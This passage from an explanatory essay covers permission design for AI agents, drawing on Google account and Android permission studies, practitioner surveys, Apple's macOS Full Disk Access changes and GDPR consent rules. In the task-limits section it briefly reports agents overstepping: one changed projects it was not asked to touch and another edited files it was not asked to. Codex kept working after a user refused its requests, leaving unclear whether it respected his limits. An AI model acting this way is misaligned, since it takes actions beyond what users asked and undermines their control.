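Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, used a similar approach with accounts, which are closer to what an AI agent connects to. They asked 214 people to install a browser extension that read the list of outside apps and services linked to their Google account. Of these, 143 had at least one app with access to account data, and those 143 had six such apps on average. The researchers then asked each person about up to three of their apps: the newest, the oldest and one chosen at random.

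| | Phone users (23 people) | Google account holders (143 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know or remember | Not counted | 33% could not recall authorizing at least one app; 49% did not know at least one had access to account data |
| Restricted access | 87% switched off at least one permission | 43% wanted to remove at least one app |
| Left access alone | 13% | 57% |

The two sets of figures differ partly because the account holders only said what they wanted to do. Balash and colleagues didn't check whether anyone removed an app, and they note that people may have overstated their intentions to please the researchers. The phone users acted on their own devices and had to live with the results. They also had about 89 apps each, so they had many more chances to find something to switch off.

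About 80% of the account holders with connected apps said they rarely or never reviewed the apps' access. The fact that someone has never removed a permission is therefore poor evidence that they still want it.

### Unwanted access or finished tasks

Suppose Ruth reviews her assistant's permissions in September and removes her payment card. The log would show the same change whether she was startled to see that the assistant could read her mail, send it and spend her money, or had finished traveling for the year. Only the first reason would suggest that she would have refused all three permissions together in March.

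The results from Google accounts fit the second explanation fairly well. Balash and colleagues found that the odds of someone wanting to remove an app were about one-sixth as high if they had used it in the past month. The odds were similarly low for apps that people found beneficial. The number of permissions an app held made almost no difference, and concern about its access had no statistically reliable effect. When describing what they would change after seeing the full list, 76 people said they would remove apps, including 41 who mentioned apps they no longer used.

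People also wanted to keep 76% of their oldest apps but only 56% of their newest, although a test found no significant difference between the groups. If people mainly regretted old grants they had forgotten, they should have wanted the oldest apps least. But people probably use the apps they have kept for years, and they may already have removed the old ones they regretted most.

Other answers suggest that the access itself bothered people. 52% of participants wanted to change at least one app's access, while 43% wanted to remove an app, and 61% thought at least one permission was unnecessary. Google's page offered no way to remove a single permission, so people who objected to one had to remove the app or leave all its permissions in place. People who wanted to change an app's access had nearly six times the odds of wanting to remove it.

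Participants in the phone study could make finer choices. They switched off permissions for apps they never used and for parts of apps they did use. One blocked a radio app from using his location because he already knew which stations he wanted, and another saw no reason for a note-taking app to know where she was. Participants restored only seven of the 394 permissions they switched off, so they don't seem to have missed most of them, at least within two weeks.

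Leaving a permission in place is just as ambiguous. Participants pressed the button to keep sharing their data in response to 25% of the messages. One later said she had been at work and would otherwise have changed the setting.

The phones ran versions of Android that asked users to accept all of an app's permissions when they installed it, and Google's consent screens were often all-or-nothing too. People had accepted permissions as a bundle and later objected to some of them, so none of this regret can be blamed on staged requests.

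### Letting unused permissions expire

Android 11 and later versions withdraw sensitive permissions from apps that the phone's owner hasn't used for a few months. An app has to request them again if the owner returns to it, though owners can exempt apps. Google began extending the feature to older versions of Android in December 2021. Facebook introduced a similar policy for outside apps after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a personality quiz collected data from millions of people.

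The Google account survey gives good reason to expect that people would welcome periodic requests to reapprove access. For about one in five of the apps they were asked about, participants hadn't used the app recently or couldn't remember when they last had, and recent use was among the best predictors of whether they wanted to keep an app. When Balash and colleagues asked how often Google should make people reapprove their apps, 59% chose once a year and 29% once a month. These are stated preferences, though, and people might find the requests tedious in practice.

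AI agents need a different version of the rule. Ruth uses her assistant every day, so a timer on the whole assistant would never run out, even if the assistant hadn't used her payment card since June. Each permission would need its own timer. The timer would also have to distinguish between access the user's requests require and access the agent merely uses. Otherwise, an assistant that searches the whole inbox for every question would never lose its access to old mail.

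Expiry could break tasks that run rarely, such as filing a tax return once a year. It also leads to new requests, and frequent ones might eventually lead a user to grant access they had been right to refuse. The experiments on disclosure found that people revealed somewhat more when a computer asked a second time. A long expiry period for calendar access and a short one for spending would limit both problems.

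### Showing the total

Showing people all the access they have granted can help, even when the message that leads them there is about only one kind of data. In the phone study, 68% of the permissions people switched off after a message covered a different kind of data from the one in the message. A message about location, for example, led them to an app's settings, where they could see everything else the app could use. Among the Google account holders, 95% said the page listing their connected apps helped them understand what was linked to their account.

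Software practitioners want something similar for AI agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 57.9% asked for lasting records or audit logs, and 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what an agent had accessed. One interviewee wanted a permanent place to check which permissions were active. Yet 42.1% said they sometimes skipped an agent's reasoning or stopped reading it early because of time, fatigue or too much information. Practitioners who ask for a full log may therefore be satisfied to have one but not read it.

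The main drawback of a summary is that it takes up the user's attention. Almuhimedi and colleagues sent 125 messages. Participants ignored a third of them, and only 17 led directly to a restriction. People were less likely to open the settings when they got a second message about the same kind of data four days later. In the Google account survey, 55% wanted a monthly reminder to review their apps and 37% wanted a yearly one. Either seems more sensible than a daily message.

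Listing "Read mail" and "Send mail" on separate lines may also hide the danger of combining them. A summary would need to describe what the permissions allow together, much as one prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment did.

### Approving a plan or limiting access to a task

Some agents can show the user a plan and ask for approval before they start work. If the approved plan also set the agent's permissions, the user would decide on all the access for one task at once. Claude Code's users reject far more plans than single actions, though they may only want a different approach. A plan lets the user object to a combination of steps before the agent starts on them.

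Agents choose many of their steps as they go, so a plan loose enough to allow for surprises may permit almost anything, while a strict one will lead to more requests. A refusal can also be hard to interpret. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on working. He couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits he had tried to set. The researchers suggest letting users choose between denying one action and ruling out an entire approach, such as anything that would require a password.

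Task-based limits would give an agent only the access its current task needs and withdraw it afterward. This approach comes closest to least privilege, and practitioners say they prefer it. In the same survey, 81.3% of respondents were more likely to grant access when its scope was clearly bounded, and 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. Almost all (98.1%) were more comfortable with permission to read than permission to make changes.

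Two interviewees' experiences show why limits on an agent's access have to match the task. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another found that an agent with full permission had created extra files and edited a project's introductory page. Both agents stayed within their permissions, but those permissions were broader than the tasks required. Tighter ones would have prevented some of the extra changes.

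Someone has to define those tighter permissions for every task, and Nandakumara's account suggests that companies put this off even when they believe in it. Software could propose the limits, but users would have to trust its judgment or check it. Task-based limits also help little when a personal assistant has a job that never ends, such as answering mail.

### Apple's changes to Full Disk Access

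Full Disk Access is a Mac permission that lets an app read almost everything on the computer, including mail, messages and browsing history. In October 2026, Apple announced that it would require "very explicit user action" before an app could receive it, citing the growing risk from AI agents. In *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, Heer (2026) connects the announcement to a dispute about Meta's Muse. The journalist Jason Aten wrote in *Inc* that Muse read and uploaded his messages although he had declined to connect them. Meta replied that Muse needed both Full Disk Access and a separate connection to Messages. The developer Jeff Johnson tried to reproduce the incident and concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point. Heer found the sequence of events confusing, which suggests that it can be hard to establish what an agent was allowed to do.

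Apple's new controls appeared in November in a test version of macOS 27.3. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, describes the steps:

1. The user adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, and the default button offers to choose particular folders.
2. To grant everything, the user must instead click "Bypass System Protections".
3. The Mac then lists each type of data the app could reach, and the user must click a red "OK" button for every one.
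4. Only then can the user turn on full access, enter a password and confirm the change.

Apple also split the permission to control other apps. Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, gives the example of letting an automation tool control Mail but not Messages. According to Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, the menu bar also lists the apps that have full access.

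This is an unusually direct attempt to make people look at everything the single switch includes before accepting it, and it lets them choose a smaller set. No published results show how many people now refuse, choose folders or click through. Viticci expects experienced users to click through "happily" and thinks others may become more willing to install agents because they can restrict the agents to certain folders. If so, the controls would reduce each agent's access but increase the number of people who use one.

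The new controls apply only to new requests. A user who gave an agent full access in September keeps that grant and isn't asked to reconsider it, though the reminders may make it more noticeable. Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, reports that testers complained about a menu-bar indicator they couldn't dismiss, and that one found it especially annoying for apps that already had permission. Some annoyed users could remove access they don't need, but they could also learn to ignore the indicator.

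The controls also burden ordinary software. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, found that only a handful of the apps with full access on one of his computers were backup programs, the use Apple had emphasized. The others included app launchers, a news reader and a football game. Tsai complained that apps had no way to specify which folders they needed, so developers had to write instructions for users, and that users could not grant read-only access. Critics also point out that Apple's own assistant, Siri, doesn't go through the same steps, which gives Apple a commercial reason to make rival agents harder to set up.

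Apple has since addressed one of these complaints. Pandey (2026) reports in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* that a later test version added "Private Folders", which let an app request specific sensitive folders. This is better for least privilege, but it also makes staged requests easier, because an agent that once had to ask for the whole disk can now ask for one folder today and another next week. Whether users grant less overall will depend partly on whether each new request shows the folders the agent already has.

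### Specific consent in European law

European data-protection law favors separate requests. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". If a company wants to use personal data for several purposes, people should generally be able to agree to some and refuse others. A single button that accepts everything an agent might do with an inbox, a calendar and a bank account would be hard to reconcile with this.

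But a company can ask for separate answers at the same time. A setup screen that lists four permissions with a switch for each can let the user see all of them and still refuse some. The law therefore doesn't force a company to choose between getting specific consent and requesting everything at once.

The regulation also says that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Applied strictly, this rule would push companies to change products where one click grants access but removing it means visiting two companies' settings pages. But the rule covers only processing that relies on consent. A company can sometimes use another legal basis, such as needing to process data to provide a service the user has signed up for. That basis might cover an assistant that reads mail at its user's request.

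Specific consent also does little about combinations of permissions, because a company can explain each request clearly without mentioning the others.
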